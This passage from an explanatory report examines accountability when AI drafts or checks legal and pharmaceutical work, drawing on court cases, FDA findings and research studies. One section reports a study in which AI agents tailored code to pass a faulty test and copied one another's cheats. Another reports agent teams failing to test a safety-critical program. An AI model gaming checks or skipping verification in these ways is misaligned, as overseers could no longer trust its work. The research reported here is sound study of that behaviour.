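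The *Iovino Response to Show Cause Order* made a weaker version of this argument, blaming errors on good-faith reliance on AI tools in paid subscriptions, including Westlaw. Good faith was no defense in *Lexos*, but a judge could consider the quality of the tool when deciding whether an inquiry was reasonable.

The decided cases were also poor tests of the question, because no one in them defended a checker that had performed well in testing. Wilkins and Ellis accepted the blame, Mostafavi said he had not known that AI often invents sources, and Failla did not believe Feldman.

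Courts would probably lose little by letting software check whether a cited decision exists and contains the quoted words, because that only requires comparing texts. The case for personal reading is much stronger when checking whether the decision supports the argument, because that is the judgment the lawyer's signature certifies. For now, a lawyer should assume that a court will expect a person to do both checks. If courts relax that demand, a competent lawyer will need to know how often the software misses errors, especially the kind that the drafting AI makes.

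### What a second AI catches

Suppose an AI drafts a brief with 40 citations and gets two of them (5%) wrong. Another AI checks the brief and misses 10% of errors. If its misses are unrelated to the drafter's weaknesses, an average of 0.2 bad citations remain per brief, or one for every five briefs.

Now suppose the checker shares half of the drafter's blind spots, meaning that half of the drafter's errors always look right to the checker too. It misses that half completely and 10% of the rest:

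0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%

An average of 1.1 bad citations per brief now remain after checking. If every citation is equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others, the share of briefs with at least one bad citation rises from about 18% to about 67%.

Adding more checkers with the same blind spots hardly helps:

| AI checks | Bad citations left if misses are independent | Bad citations left if every checker shares the same half of the drafter's blind spots |
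|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| One | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Two | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| Three | 0.002 | 1.001 |

This may be why running a brief through several platforms felt safer to Mostafavi than it was. The example also shows how a supplier's accuracy figures can be correct but misleading. A supplier that tested its checker on mistakes made by people could report a miss rate of 10%, while a law firm using it on AI drafts could have a miss rate of 55%.

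The 50% overlap is only an assumption, but researchers have measured how often language models give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models and found substantial agreement on questions that both got wrong. In one dataset, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of such questions, although the two have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, so switching to a more accurate checker may not make the check more independent. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Random guessing would have put about 23% of the models on the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from roughly that level to 100%, depending on the question.

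The evidence closest to legal work comes from Colombia. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions without internet access. On multiple-choice questions, models that erred picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of the models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In written answers, only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct.

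All three studies tested how models answer questions, not how well they check someone else's answers. A model that misremembers a decision may still notice the error when it has the decision's text. If so, the material the checker works from could matter more than which company built the checker. For example, ChatGPT with access to a legal database might be a more independent check on ChatGPT's draft than Claude working from memory.

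### Agents that copy one another's cheating

Even an accurate checker may not stop bad work from spreading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six commercial models.

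When Vaid had agents work alone, only 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of submissions, which automatically labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated as well, against 4% of those that saw only honest work. After a warning from an honest agent, 82% still cheated if the record showed the cheat as accepted, but only 20% did if the cheat had no label.

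In one experiment, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic label. It read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The reviewer ran on the same model as the workers, so its accuracy is a counterexample to the pessimistic calculation above. A model can check its own kind of work very well, at least when the rule is explicit and the violation is visible in the work. But the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could use it as a template. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat there, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated anyway.

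These percentages do not carry over to legal or medical work. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Still, a company that offers a log of approved work as proof of its care should know that one early mistake the checker accepted could account for many of the approvals.

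### Agents that leave the checking to the team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure like the one in *Lexos*, where several lawyers trusted that a colleague had done the work. In the study, either a single AI agent or a team of nine was asked to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favor safety over cost.

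The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the remaining two. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Statistically, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap. Another AI model read the transcripts and classified the behavior, so this finding also depends on AI checking AI. On a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were between 3 and 17 points, and the same behaviors explained them less well.

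Srinivasan and colleagues had the agents review one another's work in three arrangements, and then again with instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system. Neither version reliably closed the gap. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, let it change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The study covers only Anthropic's models, so other models may respond differently.

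A safety lead of this sort is software, so it has no legal responsibility. The company that deploys the team still decides whether to appoint one. If agents reviewed one another's work and all missed a fatal error, a claimant's lawyer could now cite this study to argue that relying on mutual review was careless supervision.

### Proof checkers and what they leave to people

Lean, a proof checker that mathematicians and programmers use, largely avoids the problem of shared blind spots. A person or an AI writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program tests every step against fixed rules of logic, so an argument's persuasiveness does not affect the result. If the program accepts the proof, and nobody has added an unproved assumption, the formal statement follows from the axioms.

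A person still has to confirm that the formal statement says what they meant. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account fall below zero. A programmer defines the balance as deposits minus withdrawals, using Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0. Lean defines subtraction on these numbers so that 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement that the balance is never below zero is then true whatever the software does, so a correct proof of it doesn't show that the software prevents overdrafts. Vaid's agents faced a cruder version of this problem, in which the code was wrong because the test it passed was wrong.

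A proof checker still greatly helps the person who has to sign off on the work. She can read one statement and the definitions behind it instead of thousands of lines of proof, and honestly certify that she has done so. Software can provide only part of this benefit for legal citations. It can compare a quotation with the published decision word for word, but lawyers have no formal language for stating that a decision supports an argument, so someone has to read the decision.

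## Supervised delegation of reserved legal work: Mazur and the AI law firms

Rule 11 makes each American lawyer who signs a brief responsible for their own inquiry into it. In England and Wales, a solicitor can delegate almost all the work of running a court case, provided the solicitor stays responsible for it. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in March 2026 in Mazur, a case about an employee who had no right to practise law. Mazur is the closest English authority on how far a solicitor can delegate litigation to an AI agent, although the case did not involve AI.

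### Work that only authorised people may carry on

The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for people authorised by a legal regulator, such as solicitors, and for certain exempt people. These activities include speaking for a client in court, probate work and "the conduct of litigation", which means starting, pursuing or defending a court claim and taking formal steps such as serving documents. Under section 14, anyone who carries on a reserved activity without being entitled to do so commits an offence and can go to prison for up to two years, unless they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that they were committing it. Unauthorised litigation is also contempt of court.

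Much of what lawyers do is not reserved. Anyone may give legal advice, and the Court of Appeal thought that writing to the other side, gathering evidence and working on a dispute before a claim starts were probably unreserved too. People may also conduct their own cases.

### The employee who issued the claim

The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys hired another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to recover more than £50,000 in fees from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. Peter Middleton, the head of commercial litigation at Goldsmith Bowers, drafted the claim form, submitted it through the court's online system and served the later documents. He had been suspended from practice as a solicitor since 2008. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had let Goldsmith Bowers employ him on condition that a solicitor, Robert Ashall, supervised him. Ashall spoke to him regularly about individual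 cases and met him once a month to review his work.

Mazur and Stuart, who had no lawyer, noticed that Middleton had no practising certificate and argued that he was conducting litigation illegally. In September 2025 the High Court agreed with the SRA and the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, that an unauthorised employee could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under the solicitor's supervision. The judge did not decide which Middleton had been doing.

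This caused alarm because firms that handle routine claims had worked in Middleton's way for years. On the Law Society's reading, a clerk might commit a crime each time she issued a debt claim before a solicitor had approved the papers. Law centres, which are charities that give free legal help and can have as many as five caseworkers for each solicitor, had to reorganise at short notice.

### Why the Court of Appeal reversed the decision

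In the Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026), Sir Colin Birss interpreted "the conduct of litigation" as the tasks involved. To "carry on" that conduct is to direct and control those tasks and be responsible for them. When a clerk issues a claim for a solicitor, it is therefore the solicitor who carries on the conduct of litigation. The clerk commits no offence, because section 14 punishes only carrying on.

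Birss relied heavily on history. In 1883 the House of Lords held that solicitors could send law stationers to the probate registry for them, even though statute reserved the work for solicitors, because there was a real solicitor behind every application. In 1940 it dealt with a solicitor who was away from his office for weeks at a time and left a case to an experienced but unqualified clerk. The judges called such delegation "inevitable" but still ordered the solicitor to pay the other side's costs himself. Birss concluded that Parliament must have known about this practice in 2007, and he found no sign that Parliament had wanted to end it.

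The opposing argument was reasonable, because the 2007 Act expressly exempts supervised staff who do probate work or prepare certain property documents but has no matching exemption for litigation. Birss accepted that Parliament might have left it out on purpose, but he thought it unsafe to draw conclusions about one reserved activity from the detailed drafting of another.

The SRA had also weakened its own case by accepting that staff could follow detailed flow charts to start simple debt claims, even if no solicitor knew about a particular claim beforehand. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives, which brought the appeal, replied that this could be lawful only if what mattered was who stayed responsible. That seems right, because a solicitor who has never heard of a claim cannot be performing the task of issuing it.

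### How much supervision is enough

The Court of Appeal said that the level of supervision required depends on the work. For some work, the solicitor will have to approve each step before the employee takes it, but for routine work, regular meetings and a check on a sample of the files may be enough. Birss left the details to the regulators.

He later changed the wording on one important point. The Court of Appeal's *CILEX and others v Mazur and others* (2026), as first handed down, described delegation as lawful "provided the authorised individual puts in place appropriate arrangements". Under that wording, a solicitor's poor arrangements might have made the staff criminally liable. The revised judgment treats the arrangements as a matter of professional regulation, so a solicitor who supervises badly will usually face the SRA, and the employee will not face prosecution. The barrister Gordon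 Exall, who follows the case on his blog, called the revisions small but significant (Exall (2026)).

A worker can still commit an offence if the solicitor's supervision is too thin. Lady Justice Andrews agreed with Birss but added that the worker must "in truth" be acting on the solicitor's behalf, which is not the case if the solicitor's role is a pretence. The Institute conceded that a solicitor on a year's sabbatical would not be taking responsibility for cases that staff ran in the meantime, but said that a week's holiday would make no difference. The judges did not say how long an absence would be too long.

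Under the SRA's *Effective supervision* guidance, updated in June 2026, a supervisor may need some awareness of every file if the work is high-risk. A small sample may be enough if the work is standardised and low-risk, but it should include work that the employee did not offer for review. The SRA also expects solicitors to record why they chose their supervision arrangements. According to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, the SRA may take enforcement action if an unauthorised person is in effect deciding strategy or dealing with the court as though the case were their own.

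### Does the reasoning cover an AI agent?

Section 14 applies to "a person". An AI agent is not a person, so it cannot commit the offence, however much of the case it runs. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reports that Philip Young, who founded the AI-based law firm Garfield.Law, made this point soon after the High Court's ruling. He argued that his software could not conduct litigation in the statutory sense, so the ruling did not affect his firm.

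The Court of Appeal's later reasoning helps him. If carrying on litigation means being responsible for it, software cannot carry it on, because software cannot be responsible for anything. The solicitor who uses the software can, just as the solicitor in 1883 could carry on a probate application that someone else took to the registry. The SRA's flow charts are also close to a computer program, since they set out exactly what the employee must do, what to consider and when to ask for help. It would be odd if the law let a clerk follow such a chart but not a machine.

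This does not protect everyone who sells such a machine, because a company is a person in law. In *Baxter v Doble* (2023), the High Court found that a legal executive and her company had contravened section 14 by running a landlord's possession claim, though they escaped liability because they could not reasonably have known they were committing an offence. No solicitor was involved, and people who represent themselves cannot pass their right to conduct litigation to anyone else. A technology company that offered to run customers' court cases with an AI agent and no solicitor might be in the same position. Its case would be stronger if it only supplied a tool that customers used to run their own cases.

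The arguments against extending *Mazur* concern supervision more than the wording of section 14. Birss was describing a long practice of delegating to people. A solicitor can ask a clerk why she took a step, and the SRA can make rules that bind her even though she is unauthorised. She also risks prosecution if she takes over a case that nobody is really supervising, which gives her a reason to object that an AI agent lacks. The separate offence for employers wouldn't cover an AI agent's work, since it requires an employee to have committed the section 14 offence. A solicitor who let an AI agent run cases without reading its work would therefore probably answer to the SRA and not to a criminal court, even if the supervision was a pretence of the kind that worried Andrews.

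Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's Technology and Law Committee, worries that a named solicitor could end up giving only nominal review to the work of a system that chooses the next procedural step, writes the document and files it. He compares the lawyer to a fuse, the part of a circuit that is there to fail when something goes wrong, because the lawyer has little control over the system but takes the blame for it. To avoid this, Datoo, like Artzt and deVadoss, wants lawyers to have the capability, authority and time to exercise real judgment.

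A solicitor, unlike a fuse, can refuse work. A firm owner who takes on more AI-drafted claims than anyone can read has chosen that risk, and it is fair to hold the owner responsible for it. The fuse comparison works better for an employed solicitor who, like the pharmacist with three hundred letters, does not set her own workload. Naming her as the responsible person gives the client someone to complain about, but it does not make the documents more accurate.

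Before the appeal, the law firm CMS reported that the Law Society had urged the SRA to explain how *Mazur* applies to AI used in litigation. The SRA answered in part with a warning notice in August 2026, having received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the previous year (New Law Journal). The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026) states that solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepare it. The notice does not answer Datoo's harder question of when a system stops being the solicitor's tool and starts to run the case. According to Legal Futures, the June guidance allows firms to use AI tools to support supervision as long as an authorised individual remains accountable for the process and the work. So a firm could probably use an AI checker to pick out the files a solicitor should read, but could not treat the checker as the supervisor.

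### Garfield.Law and LawFairy

The SRA had already dealt with these problems in practice. In 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Its software drafts the letters and court documents and guides the client through the process up to the trial.

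The SRA described several safeguards when it announced the decision:

- Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong.
- The system cannot propose case law, given the risk of invented decisions.
- It takes a step only after the client has approved it.
- The firm must carry insurance, and it supervised claims more closely in the launch phase.

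The client's approval is a limited check. A builder who is owed money can confirm the amount and decide whether to sue, but probably cannot tell whether the claim form leaves out something the judge will need, so the solicitor has to check for that. Young told Legal Futures that a qualified solicitor checked each document before it went out. At that time, the solicitor was Young himself.

This is the strict end of the Court of Appeal's scale, and it limits how far the firm can grow. If each check takes ten minutes, one solicitor can check about 45 documents in a 7.5-hour day. Young planned to move eventually to checking a sample. After the High Court's decision in *Mazur*, however, he said he would recruit more solicitors if there were too many documents for him to read, and would add automated checks to the human ones. The Court of Appeal has since made sampling easier to defend, at least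 for simple debt claims. How much a sample would reveal depends on its size and on how rare the errors are.

Young also had a commercial reason to expect little trouble. He estimated that 70% to 80% of debts are paid or otherwise resolved after a formal letter demanding payment, before anyone starts a claim. The work up to that point is not reserved.

For a television documentary, Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared a claim for a builder who was owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know which documents were whose, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information. She thought Garfield's were a good attempt but would leave the judge with quite a few questions. One claim proves little about quality in general, but the result suggests that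 a solicitor who checks Garfield's work should look for errors and also for omissions, which are harder to spot when skimming a finished document.

The SRA expected Garfield to be the first of many such firms, and LawFairy followed in 2026. The SRA's accountability rules apply to every firm it regulates, so using AI for most of the work does not change who is accountable for it.

### A rule that did not exist: Cork v Smith

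In the best-documented English failure of 2026, an AI tool used at Pinsent Masons, a large commercial law firm with a written AI policy, invented a piece of legislation. Judge Mullen reconstructed what happened from 59 pages of chat records in the High Court case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026). Garfield's ban on case law would not have prevented this error, because the tool invented legislation.

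An insolvency practitioner was changing firms, and Pinsent Masons asked the court to transfer his cases to someone else. Judges usually grant these requests without a hearing, and there is no opponent to point out mistakes. The judge, Mullen, asked what power he had to release the outgoing liquidator from liability. The firm quoted rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules as giving him that power. The real rule 12.37(5) concerns who may apply to replace an administrator.

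A junior solicitor, called Lawyer A in the judgment, had got the quotation from an AI tool that the firm was piloting. The tool's output included a warning that the wording might not be exact and that Lawyer A should check it on the government's legislation website. Lawyer A sent the text to Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, without mentioning either AI or the warning. Poulton had once looked for such a power and failed to find it, so she assumed that Lawyer A had now found it. Steven Cottee, the partner, accepted the quotation without question and replied that the draft letter looked "good to go". Poulton then gave the letter only a cursory review, because Cottee had already been through it.

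Lawyer A went back to the tool before sending the letter. It couldn't find the official text and again recommended checking or, if that was impossible, removing the quotation marks and rewriting the passage as a paraphrase. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks but left the invented words as they were, and sent the letter nine minutes later.

When Mullen pointed out that the text did not exist, Lawyer A pasted the full text of the real rule into the tool. Its reply now correctly stated that the wording appeared nowhere in the rule and included advice that the firm admit this frankly. This fits the suggestion that a model may detect its own errors of recall once it has the source. But Lawyer A asked for an explanation of why the firm had cited the rule, and told Poulton that the quotation had been a summary. Poulton believed the quotation was based on real research and said the letter should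 explain how Lawyer A had reached that conclusion. Lawyer A copied her message into the tool, which produced a list of provisions that the invented text could have summarised. Poulton approved the result without showing it to Cottee, and the firm sent the court a second misleading letter.

Two senior lawyers had approved the first letter before it went out, which is as much prior approval as anyone in *Mazur* had asked for. Their approval achieved nothing because neither of them looked up the rule. The firm's policy already required a qualified person to check AI-assisted work, but Cottee and Poulton did not know that AI had been used.

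Mullen held that they should have checked anyway. He followed the High Court's 2025 decision in *Ayinde*, which requires lawyers to check AI research against an authoritative source before using it in court, even if a colleague did the research. On this point English law is close to *Lexos*, even though *Mazur* allows delegation. A solicitor may be able to check only a sample of routine debt claims, but should read any rule quoted in a letter to a judge before approving the letter.

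Mullen publicly admonished Cottee, Poulton and the firm. He accepted that neither Cottee nor Poulton had meant to mislead him, but they remained accountable for the work of the people they supervised. The firm had already reported itself to the SRA and agreed to pay the extra costs it had caused its former clients. Mullen thought he might have taken no further action if the second letter had given the true explanation and a proper apology.

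Cottee and Poulton do not fit Datoo's description of a fuse, because each had the authority to stop the first letter and could have checked the rule in a few minutes. The judgment names both of them but not Lawyer A, who knew the most about where the quotation came from. Mullen found Lawyer A's conduct "very troubling" and considered starting contempt proceedings. He decided they would be disproportionate, given the limited harm and Lawyer A's inexperience, and that naming Lawyer A would first require another round of submissions. He had heard no evidence from Lawyer A and made no final findings of fact, so he left the SRA to investigate whether Lawyer A had honestly believed the statements made to the court in the two letters.

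## A drug maker that let AI agents write its quality records: the Purolea warning letter

Anyone could have looked up the invented rule in *Cork v Smith*, but when an AI agent leaves something out, a reviewer has nothing to look up. This happened at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, whose owner had AI agents write the documents that controlled production. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the factory in October 2025. Its warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), has a subsection headed "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing". The letter was the fourth from the FDA to mention AI and the first to discuss AI in quality systems in detail, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

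A warning letter states the FDA's view of the law, which a court might not share. The company has 15 working days to respond. If it does not fix the problems, the FDA can seek to seize its products or get an injunction.

### What the agents wrote and what they left out

The owner told the inspectors that she had used AI agents to help the company comply with FDA rules. The agents had produced the company's product specifications (the limits a drug must meet), procedures, and master production records (the templates workers follow and fill in for each batch). The FDA found that the company had failed to review these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with the rules.

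The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably gives a product of the right quality. For a cream, for example, a company might sample the top, middle and bottom of the tank in several trial batches and measure whether the active ingredient is evenly mixed. The owner replied that she had not known validation was required because the AI agent had never told her. The FDA cited her answer as an example of overreliance on AI.

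Most of the letter is about other failings. The inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the factory, and a loading door that opened the production area to the outside. Purolea had released drugs without testing them for harmful microorganisms and had not tested its ingredients properly. It also sold products for shingles and genital herpes that the FDA had never approved. The FDA did not blame AI for any of these failings, and its finding about AI does not depend on them.

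These other failings make the letter a poor guide to how the FDA would treat a well-run company that missed one error in an AI draft. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), did not think the FDA objected to drafting with AI. She thought the problem was that nobody had reviewed the documents and nobody at Purolea knew enough to see that the AI was wrong.

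### What the quality unit must approve

The rules Purolea broke are much older than its AI agents and appear in the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), the online text of the federal regulations. Under section 211.22, every drug maker must have a quality control unit, usually called the quality unit, with authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs and to review production records for errors. The unit must also approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The FDA relied on this last duty when it faulted Purolea for not reviewing the AI's documents.

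Section 211.100 also requires the departments concerned to draft, review and approve the production procedures before the quality unit reviews and approves them. So two groups of people should review each procedure, even if an AI agent wrote the first draft.

The small quality unit at Cosmobeauti Laboratories, a sunscreen maker, included the owner and an outside consultant. The FDA (2023) criticised them after the consultant admitted that both had backdated their review of batch records. A human's signature is therefore no defense if that person did not do the review on the recorded date.

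A drug counts as "adulterated" under federal law if its maker does not follow these rules, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. Purolea is like the pharmacist who signs two hundred letters unread and happens to harm nobody.

### How much review is enough?

Purolea had already stopped making drugs, so the FDA's remedy applies only if the company resumes production. Any output or recommendation from an AI agent would then have to be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit.

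The FDA did not explain how thorough the review must be. An agent may produce hundreds of intermediate suggestions while drafting one procedure, and the FDA presumably did not expect a person to check each one. But even if the remedy covers only finished documents, "reviewed" could mean reading a document once or tracing every number in it to a source.

The older rules on factory equipment give a partial answer. Under section 211.68, a company must check a computer system's inputs and outputs to a degree that depends on the system's complexity and reliability. One rule requires a worker to calculate a batch's yield and a second worker to verify it, but if a machine does the calculation, one person is enough. The FDA explained in the Federal Register's *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008) that it had reworded this provision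 to make clear that a person did not have to repeat every calculation by hand.

The rules on labels go further. A company that uses cut labels may have electronic equipment examine every one. If a person examines them by eye instead, a second person must verify the work. The equipment can therefore replace both people, but the company must still visually examine a sample of the finished packages.

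These machines do narrow jobs with a known right answer, and the company has to calibrate or check them routinely. A language model that writes a cleaning procedure is far more complex, and Purolea had apparently done nothing to find out how reliable its agents were. By the reasoning of section 211.68, their output needed much closer checking than a yield calculation does. An agent that only compared the figures in a batch record with approved limits might need less checking.

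### Noticing a missing requirement

More careful reading might not have helped Purolea. Hubmayr points out in *What You're Not Told by AI* that a clean and professional procedure can omit process validation without any sign that something is missing. A reviewer who confirmed every line would still approve it.

A better method is to list the legal requirements without the agent's help and look for the part of the documents that meets each one. Process validation would then show up as a gap.

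But the list has to be complete, and process validation is easy to leave out. The FDA cited section 211.100 for the requirement, but that section never uses the word "validation". It calls for procedures "designed to assure" that drugs have the strength, quality and purity their maker claims. The closest wording is in section 211.110, which covers validating the performance of processes that could make a product vary. FDA guidance from 2011 derives the requirement from the two sections together. Even if the owner had carefully compared the agent's work with section 211.100, she could still have missed the requirement.

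The reviewer therefore has to know the field already. The owner was human and could presumably have authorised herself to clear the documents, so the remedy's wording alone would not have prevented her mistake. Section 211.25 helps more, because it requires the people who supervise drug manufacturing to have suitable education, training or experience.

A company that lacks this knowledge can hire a consultant, and the FDA advised Purolea to do so if it resumed production. Under section 211.34, consultants must be qualified, and the company must record their names, addresses and qualifications. The owner had in effect used an AI agent as her consultant, and it had no qualifications to record. If a human consultant had failed to mention process validation, the FDA would still have held Purolea responsible, but Purolea might have had a claim against the consultant.

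### Relying on a supplier's tests

The letter also covers Purolea's reliance on its suppliers' tests. An ingredient supplier typically provides a certificate of analysis, which reports its test results. Under section 211.84, a drug maker may accept this certificate instead of testing the ingredient's purity, strength and quality itself. To do so, it must run at least one specific test to confirm the ingredient's identity and validate the supplier's results at appropriate intervals. Purolea had accepted certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable, and it had not adequately tested the identity of some high-risk ingredients.

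Drug makers may therefore rely on checks they did not perform, provided they keep testing the checker's reliability. Their own checks can become lighter as they gain evidence of that reliability. In a published answer about containers and closures, the FDA accepts that a company that has established a supplier's reliability can do its remaining visual examination entirely in the warehouse. A parallel rule for dietary supplements, also in the eCFR, requires the certificate to include a description of the test method, the limits and the actual results.

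A company could treat an AI agent that checks completed batch records in much the same way. For every batch, a person would confirm that the agent had compared the right record with the right version of the master record, which corresponds to the identity test. The agent would have to list each figure and the limit it applied, because a reviewer can learn very little from "passed" alone. Periodically, a qualified person would fully review a random sample of the records that the agent had passed.

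The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the passed records contain an error that the agent missed. It would have to review 149 records and find no missed errors at all:

0.98^149 ≈ 0.049

A factory that makes 30 batches a year would need about five years to collect that many. It could go faster by planting known errors in test records, but the results would cover only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

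This model is workable for checks that have a clear right answer, and unlike just telling a person to review everything, it lets the company find out how good its checker is. But it cannot yet legally replace the quality unit's review. Section 211.84 covers ingredients, containers and closures, and no similar rule lets a company accept an outside certificate instead of approving its own procedures.

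### Where the comparison with suppliers fails

Over those five years, the company would probably have gathered evidence about several different AI models. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, warns that a vendor can change a hosted model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters whenever it chooses, and the drug maker may not be able to see the change. ("GMP" is good manufacturing practice, the usual name for these rules.) A chemical supplier can change its methods too, but the drug maker can still test the chemical it receives. With AI, the company would need a contract that fixes the version or guarantees notice of changes, and a standard set of tests to rerun after each change.

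Errors can also cluster where a random sample is unlikely to find them. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations, meaning departures from normal procedure. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. But when the company compared several months of ratings by site, one packaging site had no deviations rated high-risk. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products. It relied on words like "sterile" and, when they were missing, rated some serious problems as low or medium risk.

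Suppose this tool had rated 1,000 deviations and had rated ten serious ones at the packaging site too low. A random sample of 50 would include at least one of those ten only about 40% of the time. Even then, the reviewer would see a single plausible rating and might well approve it again. Sampling each site separately or comparing the sites' overall results would help, but the company has to guess in advance which groups might matter.

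The most important difference is that no equivalent of the identity test can show whether a company's procedures are complete. A laboratory can use an inexpensive test to confirm that a drum contains glycerin without relying on the certificate, but Purolea could not have used a similar test to discover that its procedures left out a legal requirement. The supplier model therefore suits an agent that checks records against settled limits much better than one that decides what the limits and requirements should be.

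### Contractors and responsible managers

The FDA also reminded Purolea's owner that it regards contractors, such as outside factories and testing laboratories, as "extensions of the manufacturer", and that she would be responsible for the quality of her drugs regardless of any agreement with them. This is close to the nondelegable duty in *Woodland*, but stricter in one respect, because a drug can be adulterated even if everyone involved took reasonable care.

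The FDA did not apply this rule to the supplier of the AI agents. It did not need to, because the documents the agents wrote were Purolea's own. Unlike a contract laboratory, which the FDA can inspect and send its own warning letter, the supplier of a general-purpose AI agent does not make or test drugs. A drug maker may not know that a contractor uses AI. Hubmayr recommends that drug makers ask their contractors where they use AI, how they record human review, and which changes to a model or its prompts lead them to validate it again.

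Managers can also be personally criminally liable. Shipping an adulterated drug is a crime under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant knew about the violation for the basic offence. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. The Court held that the law could make someone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger" criminally liable, even if that person was otherwise innocent.

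*United States v. Park* (1975) deals more directly with delegation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. After the FDA wrote to him about rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, he consulted the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him the manager there was taking care of it. Inspectors later found rodents again, and a court fined Park $250. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and he had failed to do so. Inspectors had earlier found similar conditions at Acme's Philadelphia warehouse, so Park had reason to know his system of delegation was not working.

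A manager who keeps using an AI checker unchanged after learning that it has missed serious errors would be in much the same position as Park. Purolea's owner had full authority over her company, so the lack of a warning from the agent would probably not have protected her if prosecutors had charged her. Company officers who certify financial accounts are better protected because they commit a crime only if they know that the certificate is false.

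Such prosecutions are uncommon, but a first offence can bring up to a year in prison. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that either knew the eggs were contaminated.

The doctrine applies only to people with the power to prevent or correct a violation, so a junior reviewer who cannot stop production is an unlikely defendant. This answers part of Datoo's worry about lawyers as fuses. Under *Park*, a manager can also argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation. That argument would be hard to make for a manager who chose to use an AI agent. It might be more persuasive if the company had thoroughly tested one version of the agent and the supplier had secretly replaced it.

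### Human review in Europe's draft Annex 22

The FDA would let Purolea use any AI agent so long as a person reviewed the output. European regulators have proposed barring some kinds of AI from important manufacturing work altogether. Their proposal, *Annex 22*, is a six-page draft addition to the EU's manufacturing guidelines. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, published it for consultation in July 2025, and it was still a draft in November 2026.

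Under the draft, a "critical" use of AI is one that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Companies could use AI for these purposes only if the model no longer learns and always gives the same output for the same input, and they should not use large language models for them. A European company in Purolea's position probably could not have let a language model write its specifications, even with an expert reviewer, although it could argue that the critical step was the expert's approval and not the drafting. For non-critical uses, companies could use language models if qualified and trained staff took responsibility for ensuring that the output was suitable.

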